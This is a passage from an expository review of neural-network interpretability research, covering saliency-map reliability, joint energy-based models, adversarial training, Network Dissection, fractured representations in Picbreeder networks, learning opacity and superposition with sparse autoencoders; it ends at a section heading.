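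The network was a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the joint model labelled 92.9% of images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a Wide ResNet trained only to classify. Most of that gap arose because the joint model lacked batch normalisation, a component that rescales a layer's outputs using the other images in the batch. Removing it from the classifier lowered that model's accuracy from 95.8% to 93.6%, so the fair comparison is 92.9% with 93.6%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the same architecture scored 72.2% as a joint model and 74.2% as a pure classifier.

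The joint model's generated images were about as good as those of dedicated generators by one standard measure and clearly worse by another. *Joint Flow Matching* (2026) still lists weaker images as a drawback of the approach. Training was unstable, and Grathwohl and colleagues regularly had to restart runs with a lower learning rate or other changes. Later work has made training more stable and reduced the computation it needs, according to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), though researchers have tested such models almost entirely on images.

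In one of the 2019 experiments, researchers started from noise and changed the image until a network gave the label "car" a probability above 0.9. The ordinary classifier reached this level on unstructured noise, while the images from the joint model, trained both to classify and to generate, had visible car parts. The joint model's images therefore show more about what the network classifies as a car, although they reveal little about how its layers do the computation.

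### Gradients that anyone can change

A common way to explain an image classifier's output is to compute the input-gradient of a logit. This gradient has one number per pixel, which measures how fast the logit changes as that pixel changes. A saliency map displays these numbers as an image, with large values bright.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, proved that such a map can be unrelated to how the network classifies. Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit leaves the label probabilities unchanged, as they were for image B. But it also adds the gradient of g to each logit's gradient, and the gradient of g can be anything.

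Suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the logits are 2x₁ for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The gradient of the "cat" logit is (2, 0), so only the first pixel matters. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 5). The gradient map then marks the second pixel as more important, although it has no effect on the probability of "cat". Adding a suitable function of the image to both logits could make the map for every photograph show the same company logo.

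The difference between the two logits here is 2x₁ with or without g, so the shift doesn't affect its gradient. This fits a distinction that *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) draws between asking "why husky?" and asking why the network chose husky over Shih-tzu. The shift also leaves the gradient of the loss unchanged, since the loss depends only on the label probabilities.

But loss-gradients can also be unreliable. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a small, high-frequency wave to the loss barely changes its value but can greatly change its slope. For example, a wave with a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000 changes the loss by at most 0.001 and its slope by up to 10. When a network gives the right label a probability close to 1, the loss and its gradient are also close to zero, so random noise can dominate the map.

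These arguments only establish what is possible. In practice, the gradients of real classifiers often do pick out the object in the picture, and Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to know why. Their hypothesis relies on the generative reading of the logits. Z doesn't depend on the image, so the gradient of the "cat" logit is the gradient of log p(x, cat). It shows which changes to the image would make it a more probable picture of a cat under the classifier's implicit generative model. If that model happens to match the distribution of real cat pictures, the gradient map will look sensible.

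### Four versions of one ResNet

To test the hypothesis, Srinivas and Fleuret trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways. The baseline learned only to classify. Another version added *score-matching*, which fits the gradient of the model's log-density to that of the real data by minimising

E[ trace(∇² log p) + ½ ‖∇ log p‖² ]

The trace measures curvature, and making it negative puts real images near peaks of the density. The other term makes the gradient at those images small. The *anti-score-matching* version pushed the curvature in the opposite direction, up to a limit, to make the hidden generative model worse. The *gradient-norm* version only penalised large gradients.

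The researchers measured the hidden models with the GAN-test. They started from random inputs, changed the pixels to raise the logit of a chosen class, and had a separately trained classifier label the resulting images. The score is the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the intended class.

| Version | Classification accuracy | GAN-test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 78.01% | 59.47% |
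| Score-matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient-norm | 76.60% | 80.07% |

To test the gradients as explanations, the researchers replaced the pixels each map ranked least important with the image's mean value. If the ranking is right, the network should still classify well. The score-matching and gradient-norm versions did best and the anti-score-matching version did worst. Because some networks might tolerate damaged images better than others, the researchers repeated the test using the baseline network to classify all the images and each of the four versions in turn to rank the pixels. The score-matching and gradient-norm versions again did best, and their gradients predicted the baseline's behaviour better than the baseline's own gradients did.

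Lower accuracy can't explain the clearer maps, because the anti-score-matching version was more accurate than the score-matching one and had the worst maps. The role of the hidden generative model is less certain, because the gradient-norm version had the best GAN-test score in this comparison even though its objective had no explicit generative term. Score-matching was also sensitive to its settings. In a wider search, one combination scored 85.64% on the GAN-test and another scored 40.72%, well below the baseline.

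The repeated pixel test also has a less favourable interpretation. If another network's gradients explain the baseline better than the baseline's own gradients do, those better explanations can't reflect anything specific to the baseline. They may mostly show where the object is, which any accurate classifier probably uses.

### Eleven mixtures of two objectives

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the balance between the two objectives in small steps. They trained joint energy-based models to maximise

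α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

where c rescales the generative term so that both terms influence the parameters to a similar degree. With α = 0 the network only classifies, and with α = 1 it only generates. The researchers used 11 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They trained a separate series for each of three collections of images, with a Wide ResNet whose design stayed fixed within the series, and compared the networks with people on six benchmarks.

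| Benchmark | What people did | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Chose which of two distorted patches looked more like the original | 0.6 |
| Gloss | Rated how shiny computer-generated surfaces looked | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty | Labelled photographs, about 51 people to each | 0.8 |
| Generalisation | Labelled distorted photographs | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape or texture | Labelled images with one object's shape and another's texture | 0.5 to 0.6 |
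| Important regions | Clicked on the parts that helped them recognise an object | 0.3 |

Neither pure objective was best on any benchmark. The last benchmark compared the networks' attribution maps, which show how much each part of an image matters, with maps of where people had clicked. The pure classifier's maps were diffuse and fragmented. At α = 0.3, the maps were concentrated on the regions people had clicked, and at higher values they became less focused again.

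When Chang Ortega and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, a network trained only to classify predicted people's judgments of gloss better than one trained only to generate. In 2021 Storrs and colleagues had found that a generative network predicted these judgments better than a ResNet trained on labels. That seemed to favour generative learning, but their two networks also had different architectures. Chang Ortega and colleagues' network trained on an equal mixture of the two objectives did better than both of the 2021 networks.

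The poor results at α = 1 are less informative than they look, because the purely generative network was never trained on labels. The scores it gave them were arbitrary, so it could hardly do well on benchmarks that required it to label images. The tendency to classify by shape rather than texture kept rising with α, to about 0.7 in the best mixtures, compared with about 0.96 for people. The shape and texture optimum at α = 0.5 to 0.6 therefore seems to come from counting accuracy as well.

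On four of the benchmarks, including the one with attribution maps, the networks received a shorter code for each image instead of its pixels. The codes came from a frozen autoencoder, a network that others had trained to compress and restore images. Even the pure classifier therefore depended on a kind of generative training. The researchers found that the autoencoder alone did worse than the mixtures, and that a classifier trained directly on pixels was about as accurate as the one trained on codes.

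A bigger problem is that the attribution maps show the gradient of the network's energy, converted back into pixels with the autoencoder's decoder. The energy includes the shift g, which label training leaves undetermined, so the pure classifier's maps could look fragmented even if it relied on exactly the regions that people clicked. Adding some generative training clearly made the energy maps more human-like, but this doesn't establish that the network's reasons for choosing labels changed in the same way.

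### Human-like but still opaque

Even a perfect match with the human maps wouldn't make a network interpretable, because agreement with people's clicks measures plausibility, not faithfulness. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg. An explanation is plausible if it satisfies people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output.

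Even when a model works well, an explanation of its answer can seem plausible to people without being faithful to what the model used. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a model that correctly answered a question about a picture by using the surface and lines of a sports court, while people looked at the players. A map highlighting the players would match people's attention better but misrepresent what the model used. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) measured plausibility and fidelity separately in classifiers that could take shortcuts. Training methods that made explanations more plausible improved their fidelity less consistently, and one method that made a classifier more resistant to shortcuts lowered their fidelity.

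Human-likeness might still help with one kind of understanding. If a network makes the same mistakes as people, a person can predict its output by considering what they would answer. But this requires no knowledge of the network's internals, and it fails without warning on any input where the network and people differ. People recognise faces without being able to say how, so a network that copied human vision exactly would be as hard to explain as human vision is.

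### Adversarial training

A network can also get clearer gradients without any generative term. Changes too small for people to notice can make an ordinary classifier give the wrong label. Adversarial training protects against this by replacing the average loss with the average worst-case loss, where θ stands for the parameters and δ for a change to the image no larger than ε:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

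At each step, the training program searches for the small change to an image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the changed image. The network still learns only to predict labels.

Training a network against small pixel changes also shrinks its loss-gradient. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the worst change moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so for small ε the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values in the gradient. Training therefore penalizes that sum, and the network stays sensitive to a pixel only if this improves accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty. The resulting saliency map has only a few bright areas. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) develops this argument mathematically.

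Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained one ResNet-50 with the ordinary objective and another with the adversarial one. They then altered images to activate a chosen unit in the last layer before the logits as strongly as possible. With the ordinary network, this usually produced a meaningless pattern or an image close to the starting one. With the adversarially trained network, recognisable features such as stripes appeared, and a given unit produced the same feature whatever the starting image.

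The ordinary network also gave almost identical vectors in that layer to pairs of images that looked completely different. In the adversarially trained network, images with closely matching vectors looked alike.

The network with clearer features was less accurate on ImageNet, scoring 57.90% where the other scored 76.13%, although its accuracy under attack was 35.16% rather than 0.13%. The two networks are therefore matched for size but not for performance. On an easier version with nine broad classes, accuracy fell only from 98.01% to 92.39% and the features were just as recognisable, so the clarity doesn't depend on the network being a poor classifier. Engstrom and colleagues judged the features by eye and didn't measure how many units people could understand. A later experiment measured this for a robust ResNet.

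The effect also appears outside ResNets. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared several architectures and found that loss gradients looked like noise after ordinary training and like the input images after adversarial training. But *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made saliency maps sparser but could also make them less stable, and that smoothing the signals in the middle layers largely fixed this.

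### Reasons for the label or a picture of the class

A sceptic can object that a clear map may show the hidden generative model and not the reasons for the classification. The definition of the joint model makes this objection exact:

∇f(x)[y] = ∇ log p(y|x) + ∇ log p(x)

The gradient of a logit is the sum of two parts. The first shows which changes to the image would make the label more probable, and the second shows which would make the image itself more probable, whatever its label. In a photograph of a cat on a lawn, making the grass look more natural raises the image's probability, p(x), so this change can show up in the map for "cat" without affecting the choice of label. Better generative training makes the second part look more like real images, so the whole map may look better even if the reasons for the label stay the same. Srinivas and Fleuret draw a similar conclusion and advise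 against using logit-gradients to explain classifiers.

The objection is strong against maps made from logits or energies, including those of Chang Ortega and colleagues. It is weaker against the adversarial training results, because the improvement also appears in loss gradients, which contain only the part related to the label.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) tested whether gradients mark the pixels that carry information about the label. The researchers ranked each image's pixels by gradient, then trained new networks on datasets that kept only the top-ranked or only the bottom-ranked pixels. If the gradients are informative, the networks trained on top-ranked pixels should be more accurate. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the networks trained on bottom-ranked pixels were more accurate whenever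 the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels. For adversarially trained ResNets, the top-ranked pixels gave higher accuracy. The results also held for loss-gradients.

A newly trained network might use pixels that the original ignored, so Shah and colleagues also built a dataset where they knew which part of each image determined the label. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1 and a square pattern unrelated to the label. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so both kinds relied on the digit. But the gradients highlighted both blocks in the ordinary networks and only the digit in the adversarially trained ones.

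When the researchers always put the digit at the top, the ordinary gradients highlighted only the digit. So an ordinary network's gradient for one image seems to include places where *other* images carry the information. Shah and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simplified setting with one hidden layer.

This is better evidence about opacity than a resemblance to human maps, because the correct explanation was known in advance. Changing the training objective changed how faithful the gradients were, even though the architecture stayed the same. But all the networks compared were classifiers, so image generation can't explain the difference. Anti-score-matching likewise made a classifier's gradients worse while it remained a classifier. None of these experiments supports the idea that learning to generate makes a network more opaque. They do show that the training objective involves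 much more than the choice between p(y|x) and p(x). However, even a faithful map of important pixels doesn't reveal the algorithm the network learned.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) propose an explanation for the clearer gradients. They divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which doesn't. They prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow only the signal, and suggest that robust training brings real networks closer to this ideal.

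Among ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, those with an intermediate degree of robustness had gradients that most resembled those of a diffusion model's log-density. The resemblance was weaker in less robust and more robust networks, and excessive robustness also sharply reduced accuracy. This comparison alone can't answer the sceptic, because it uses a generative model as the standard.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers added a letter "A", unrelated to the label, to images of handwritten digits. They then added noise to either the letter or the digit. The ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger in the adversarially trained network. A full generative model would have to represent the letter as well as the digit, so the adversarially trained network's gradients probably don't just reflect a hidden generative model.

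The distinction works only if some part of the image is irrelevant. In a large and varied collection, backgrounds also carry information about the class. For example, an object with deep space behind it is unlikely to be a cow. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that even the best possible classifier's gradients might then cover the whole picture. A person would learn almost nothing from such a map, even though it would be faithful.

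## Networks with the same output and different internals

Researchers have built pairs of networks that give the same output for every input but are not equally opaque, so a network's opacity depends on more than what it computes. A saliency map shows which pixels affect the output, but it leaves out the units between the input and the output.

### Matching units to words

Comparing such networks requires a way to count the units that people can make sense of. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced one for convolutional networks, the family of image networks that includes ResNets. A unit in a convolutional network responds to the same pattern at every place in the image, so its output is a coarse map of where in the image it responds.

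Bau and colleagues assembled photographs in which people had labelled the pixels with more than a thousand concepts, including objects, textures and colours. For each unit, their program finds the level that the unit's response exceeds at only 0.5% of all places in all the photographs. It enlarges the unit's maps to the size of the photographs, marks every pixel above that level, and compares the marked pixels with the ones that people labelled "lamp", for instance:

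overlap = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

A unit counts as a lamp detector if its overlap with the lamp concept is above 0.04 and higher than its overlap with any other concept. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

The threshold is lenient. If a unit marks 10,000 pixels and people labelled 20,000 as lamps, 1,200 shared pixels are enough to pass, since 1,200 / 28,800 is about 0.042. The other 88% of the pixels the unit marked would show something other than a lamp. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the counts but not how the networks ranked, so the score is better for comparing networks than for deciding whether anyone understands a particular unit.

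### Rotating a layer

Some earlier researchers had argued that single units are no more meaningful than random mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an image network from 2012, which they had trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. They replaced each of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer with a different mixture of all 256. The mixing was a rotation, which preserves the lengths of the activation vectors and the angles between them. The rest of the network can undo a rotation exactly, so the output stays the same.

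Rotating two units can also change a network's internals without changing its output. Suppose unit r responds to red things, unit c responds to cars, and a later unit computes r + 2c. A rotation replaces r and c with u = 0.8r + 0.6c and v = −0.6r + 0.8c, and the later unit computes 2u + v, which equals r + 2c.

| Part of the image | r, c | u, v | r + 2c | 2u + v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wall | 10, 0 | 8, −6 | 10 | 10 |
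| Blue car | 0, 10 | 6, 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Red car | 10, 10 | 14, 2 | 30 | 30 |

The last two columns are identical, so nothing downstream changes. But u responds to all three things, and v responds strongly to a blue car and hardly at all to a red one, so no ordinary word describes either unit.

In AlexNet, the rotation cut the number of concepts with a detector by 80%. The count fell steadily as the rotation grew. Random mixtures of units are therefore much less meaningful than the units training produced, and a network can lose most of its readable units without changing what it computes.

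The rotated layer is far more opaque to a person who inspects units one at a time, but anyone who knows the rotation can reverse it and recover all the detectors. Only the format has become strange, which is the milder of the two kinds of foreign representation that Mann and colleagues describe.

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) studied a wider set of changes that preserve the output of networks with one hidden layer. They proved that these changes affect the hidden units only by adding, duplicating or rescaling units. The exclusive-or network y = h₁ − 2h₂ allows all three. One can double the weights into h₁ and use ½h₁ in the sum, split h₁ into two copies that each count half, or add a unit h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) with an output weight of zero. Someone who studied the activations without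 checking the output weights might mistake h₃ for an important part of the method.

Such additions can change a network's internals almost completely. Researchers often describe a layer by how similarly it responds to each pair of inputs, and Theiss and colleagues constructed networks that compute exactly the same function but have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity. The more units a network has beyond the minimum it needs, the more its internals can vary without changing its output, so scale makes this problem worse. Under certain conditions, this freedom disappears if one always picks the version with the smallest parameters overall, because a useless unit's weights add to the total.

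### What changed the number of detectors

Bau and colleagues rotated an already trained network. They also trained AlexNet in different ways to find out how training affects the count.

| Change | Recognition accuracy | Effect on detectors |
|---|---|---|
| New random starting parameters | About 50.0%, as before | Similar numbers |
| No dropout (switching off random units during training) | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
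| Batch normalisation added | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Batch normalisation made the network slightly more accurate but much harder to interpret by this measure. Bau and colleagues suspect that it evens out the scale of the units and so lets training end up at rotated versions of the layer. Batch normalisation counts here as a change of architecture, but if they are right, it makes the network harder to interpret by changing the course of training.

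Versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks also had different numbers and kinds of detectors. Training on scene labels gave the most detectors, more than training on object labels, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Self-supervised tasks, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting video frames in order, take their targets from the data instead of from human labels. Training on these tasks gave many texture detectors but few object detectors.

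Restoring colours means predicting one part of an image from another, which is close to generative modelling, so this result is weak evidence that generative training makes networks opaque. It is weak because the training data also differed and the measure favours networks trained on human labels. A unit scores only if it matches something that people have named and marked in the photographs, so a unit that responds to a useful but unnamed regularity scores nothing. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors because its input was grey.

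ResNet had the most detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suggest that depth helps, but the larger networks also have more units in the layer they examined. Tripling AlexNet's 256 units raised its detector count and left its accuracy almost unchanged. ResNets normally include batch normalisation and still had the most detectors, so the effect of batch normalisation on AlexNet may not carry over to other designs.

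### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks whose internals differ in a way that no rotation seems to explain. One set came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures, each drawn by its own small network. A visitor chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the site made the next 15 by randomly altering the favourites' networks, sometimes adding a unit or a connection. People could publish a picture, and others could continue from it.

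A Picbreeder network takes the position of one pixel and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every position draws the picture. Each hidden unit's response across all positions is also a picture, so people can see everything the unit does. This is impossible for a network that takes photographs or text.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that generates an image of a skull and converted it into an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same function. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights. After 100,000 steps, the second network produced what looked like the same skull.

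In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The network has only 24 distinct unit patterns, some of which correspond to the overall shape or to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network's units show lopsided, fragmented patterns through all 12 layers, and the symmetry appears only in the final output.

Changing a single weight also had different effects in the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved network that draws the skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swung the stem around. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually smeared or broke the picture.

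Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. The function y = |x|, which Lehman and Stanley (2026) use in a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, makes the idea of fracture concrete. A network can compute it in two ways:

y = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

y = a · max(0, x) + b · max(0, −x)

With k = a = b = 1, both formulas give the same output for every x. Lowering k to 0.5 flattens both arms of the V, because the first formula represents the symmetry once. Lowering a to 0.5 flattens only the right arm, because the second formula is fractured, meaning that it handles each side separately. Its two sides match only when a and b happen to be equal. Entanglement is the opposite fault, in which one weight controls things that ought to be separate. In the trained apple network, for example, weights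 that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

The trained network might have contained the evolved network's tidy units in rotated form, as the altered AlexNet did. Kumar and colleagues tested this by redrawing each layer along the directions in which its activations varied most, and the patterns became only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved network's skull still changed in sensible ways, while the trained network's skull still fell apart. The trained network did no better with the common max(0, x) in place of the evolved network's unusual unit functions, such as sines.

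These networks are tiny, and each has learned one picture. Kumar and colleagues examine three pictures in detail and judge by eye how orderly the networks are, although they published the results for every weight. Their choice of pictures also guarantees that a tidy solution exists, because a tidy network generated each one. There is no such guarantee for photographs or language.

Most of the evidence that large language models have the same fault comes from their outputs. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made a mistake with chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had no single method for adding. GPT-4 got both right, but the trained skull shows that correct outputs reveal little about a network's internals. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has units, may result from fractured and entangled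 internals, but they don't test this.

### What made the evolved networks tidier

Kumar and colleagues point out that gradient descent isn't necessarily the cause. Picbreeder also started with small networks and grew them, relied on human taste and had no fixed target. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later generations built on it. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley in which the same evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce finished Picbreeder images. It produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target is partly responsible for the poorer internal structure.

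Human taste may not be essential for producing a less fractured network. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a repeat of Picbreeder in which vision-language models, which process both images and text, chose the pictures. The resulting skull network still produced something that looked like a skull after most changes to its weights. It was much less fractured than the network trained by gradient descent, but no single weight neatly opened a mouth or an eye.

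The wiring also affects a network's internals. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse connections, randomised the other weights and trained by gradient descent. With the right settings, this gave partly symmetrical units. In another experiment, they started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in their layer, retraining after each round. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left much clearer patterns.

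Do and colleagues scored the results by changing each weight slightly and having a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed a skull. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero at the same final size, while their method scored above zero on all three pictures, so the score depended more on which connections remained than on how many. The score also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and was lower with more or fewer. It is a rough measure, because a weight that does nothing passes the test and a picture can stay recognizable after a change for reasons that no person understands.

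Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and the layered architecture and added a term to the objective:

total loss = picture error + λ · compression error

A second network compresses each unit's response pattern to two numbers and then rebuilds it. The compression error measures how much the rebuilt pattern differs from the original, and the factor λ sets the weight of this error in the training objective. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so training favours them. Networks trained this way to draw a Picbreeder butterfly had units with visibly more symmetrical response patterns, though not from every random start, and they drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly internals when the objective rewards them.

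Training that rewards simple patterns would be expected to make units look simpler, so Sheppard and colleagues also applied the method to a small transformer learning division modulo 97, a kind of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around after 96. The most effective version cut the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems from 98,000 to 8,000. This shows that the added term helps learning, but it doesn't show that the transformer became easier for people to understand.

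Sheppard and colleagues call the evidence on large language models mixed. Researchers have found orderly internal structures for colours and days of the week, but GPT-5 still followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues also warn against assuming that uninterpretable internals are bad, because a network might represent something well in a form unfamiliar to people.

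Lehman and Stanley looked for consequences that don't depend on how tidy the units look. They retrained networks to change one part of a picture, such as opening the skull's mouth, then trained them to change it back, and repeated this 30 times. The evolved networks kept the rest of the picture nearly intact, while the networks trained from scratch gradually ruined it, even with the best size and settings the researchers could find. When the change was instead an arbitrary X painted on one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot badly.

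Most of the new target pictures came from changing a weight in the evolved network, which could have given it an unfair advantage. It still did better when an image-editing model made the targets. The more spare units the researchers added to the evolved networks, the more those networks forgot. This suggests that extra size can make a well-organized network easier to disrupt, much as spare units allow more ways to obscure the computation in the networks of Theiss and colleagues.

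### Why training is hard to follow

Researchers who train their own network have the code, the data and every intermediate value of every weight, but they still often can't predict how training will go or explain why it went as it did. Stein and Raidl (2026) call this *learning opacity* in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* and trace it to features that training shares with complex systems in nature.

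Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with a formula from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). The tenth value is about 0.53 when the starting value is 0.51, and about 0.996 when it is 0.52. The formula is completely known and fits on one line, yet in ten steps a difference of 0.01 grows to nearly half the range from 0 to 1.

Stein and Raidl say that the exact starting weights matter less than the distribution they are drawn from. In one experiment they cite, changing a parameter of this distribution altered the test error by up to 12 percentage points. In another, it determined whether training worked at all. This fits with what Bau and colleagues found, which is that new random starting weights left the number of detectors about the same.

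But the solution itself can differ from one start to the next. When Theiss and colleagues trained networks with two hidden units on exclusive or, different starts led to six distinct networks, which fell into two families. Exclusive or can be computed in more than one way. The formula y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁) gives the same four answers as h₁ − 2h₂, but its units detect "only the first input is on" and "only the second is on" instead of counting inputs.

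Another feature is feedback. The step that training takes for one weight depends on all the others, and each step changes the steps that follow. Take a network with two weights that outputs a · b and should output 1, with the loss (ab − 1)². Each step moves a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a:

a ← a − 2ε(ab − 1)b

b ← b − 2ε(ab − 1)a

With a step size ε of 0.1, starting at a = 2 and b = 0.1, the first step moves b by 0.32 and a by only 0.016. Training ends near a = 2.03 and b = 0.49. Starting at a = 0.1 and b = 2 gives the same output with the two values exchanged. Which weight ends up large depends on where training started and how each weight affected the other, not on the target.

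Anyone can work this out on paper for two weights. Stein and Raidl argue that feedback is a likely reason why nobody has a usable theory of how the individual weights develop in a network with billions of them. Researchers have to run experiments and generalise from them, with the usual risks of biased designs and results that others can't reproduce.

Training also depends on the data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite a study by Koh and Liang in which an imperceptible change to one training image flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images. In other studies, showing easy examples first changed how fast a network learned and how well it did on new data.

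Stein and Raidl conclude that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because a process without these features would no longer be the same kind of learning. That may be true of opacity about *training*, but it doesn't mean the finished network must be hard to understand. The Picbreeder skull came from random mutations and the arbitrary choices of strangers, and nobody could have predicted it, yet its network is the easier of the two skull networks to understand.

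### The training procedure as a suspect

The training procedure may contribute to opacity through the kind of network it produces, whether or not anyone can follow the procedure itself. The usual objective measures only the network's output, and many settings of the same weights give nearly the same output. Which setting training reaches therefore partly depends on the starting weights, the order of the training steps and any growth of the network along the way. The categories of architecture, objective, scale and deployment don't cover these factors.

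The two skull networks have the same layered architecture, the same size and practically the same output, so none of these can explain why one is tidier. But the ways they were produced differ in several respects. For example, Picbreeder had no fixed target, which is a difference in objective as much as in procedure. The later experiments produced tidier networks by changing the wiring or the objective while keeping gradient descent. The procedure is therefore only one of the causes, and nobody has measured how much it contributes.

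At least in small networks that draw pictures, an engineer can get more orderly internals while still using gradient descent and producing a similar picture. No one has yet tested whether this would make a large language model easier to understand.

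## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

A network is easier to trace if each unit has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which most weights had to be exactly zero. They kept a GPT-2-style transformer and its next-token objective, and varied how many weights could be nonzero, down to about 1 in 1,000. They hoped the sparsity would also discourage superposition, a common explanation for why the units of ordinary networks are hard to read.

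### Three concepts in two units

In superposition, concepts share units. The popular introduction *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains why a network might store more concepts than it has units. With one concept per unit, 1,000 units could represent at most 1,000 concepts.

Two units can store three concepts if each concept has its own combination of values:

cat = (1, 0)

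car = (−0.5, 0.87)

tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

Drawn on paper, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. When several concepts are present, their values add up. To read a concept, a later layer multiplies each unit's value by that concept's number for the unit, adds the two products and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Present in the image | Unit values | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for tree |
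|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Cat, and a faint car (half strength) | 0.75, 0.43 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept that appears alone comes through perfectly. Two concepts together weaken each other, and a faint one can vanish next to a strong one. All three together cancel out. This is called interference, and it does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1 image out of 100, two or more appear together in about 3 images out of 10,000.

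This arrangement makes the units harder to interpret by inspection. The first unit's value changes with all three concepts, so no single word describes it. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Bau and colleagues could have recovered every detector by undoing their rotation of AlexNet's units, but no rotation can turn two units into three separate detectors.

A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other causes of polysemanticity. One occurs in the rotated AlexNet, where the concepts are at right angles to each other but not aligned with the units.

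### Untangling with a second network

Sparse autoencoders try to undo superposition after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that takes a layer's activations x, spreads them over a much larger number of hidden units f, and rebuilds x from those:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The last term penalises activity, so training favours having only a few hidden units, which researchers call features, active at a time. In the toy example, three features with the directions for cat, car and tree would turn the unit values (1, 0) into (1, 0, 0), which is easy to interpret. But they would turn the values for "cat and car" into (0.5, 0.5, 0) and rebuild only half of the original activation, so the interference doesn't disappear entirely.

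*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The method has become a standard tool, but Anthropic found that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Gao and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a circuit made of such features may partly reflect the abstractions researchers chose, as well as what the model does. They instead trained the network so that it needs less untangling.

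### Training under a limit

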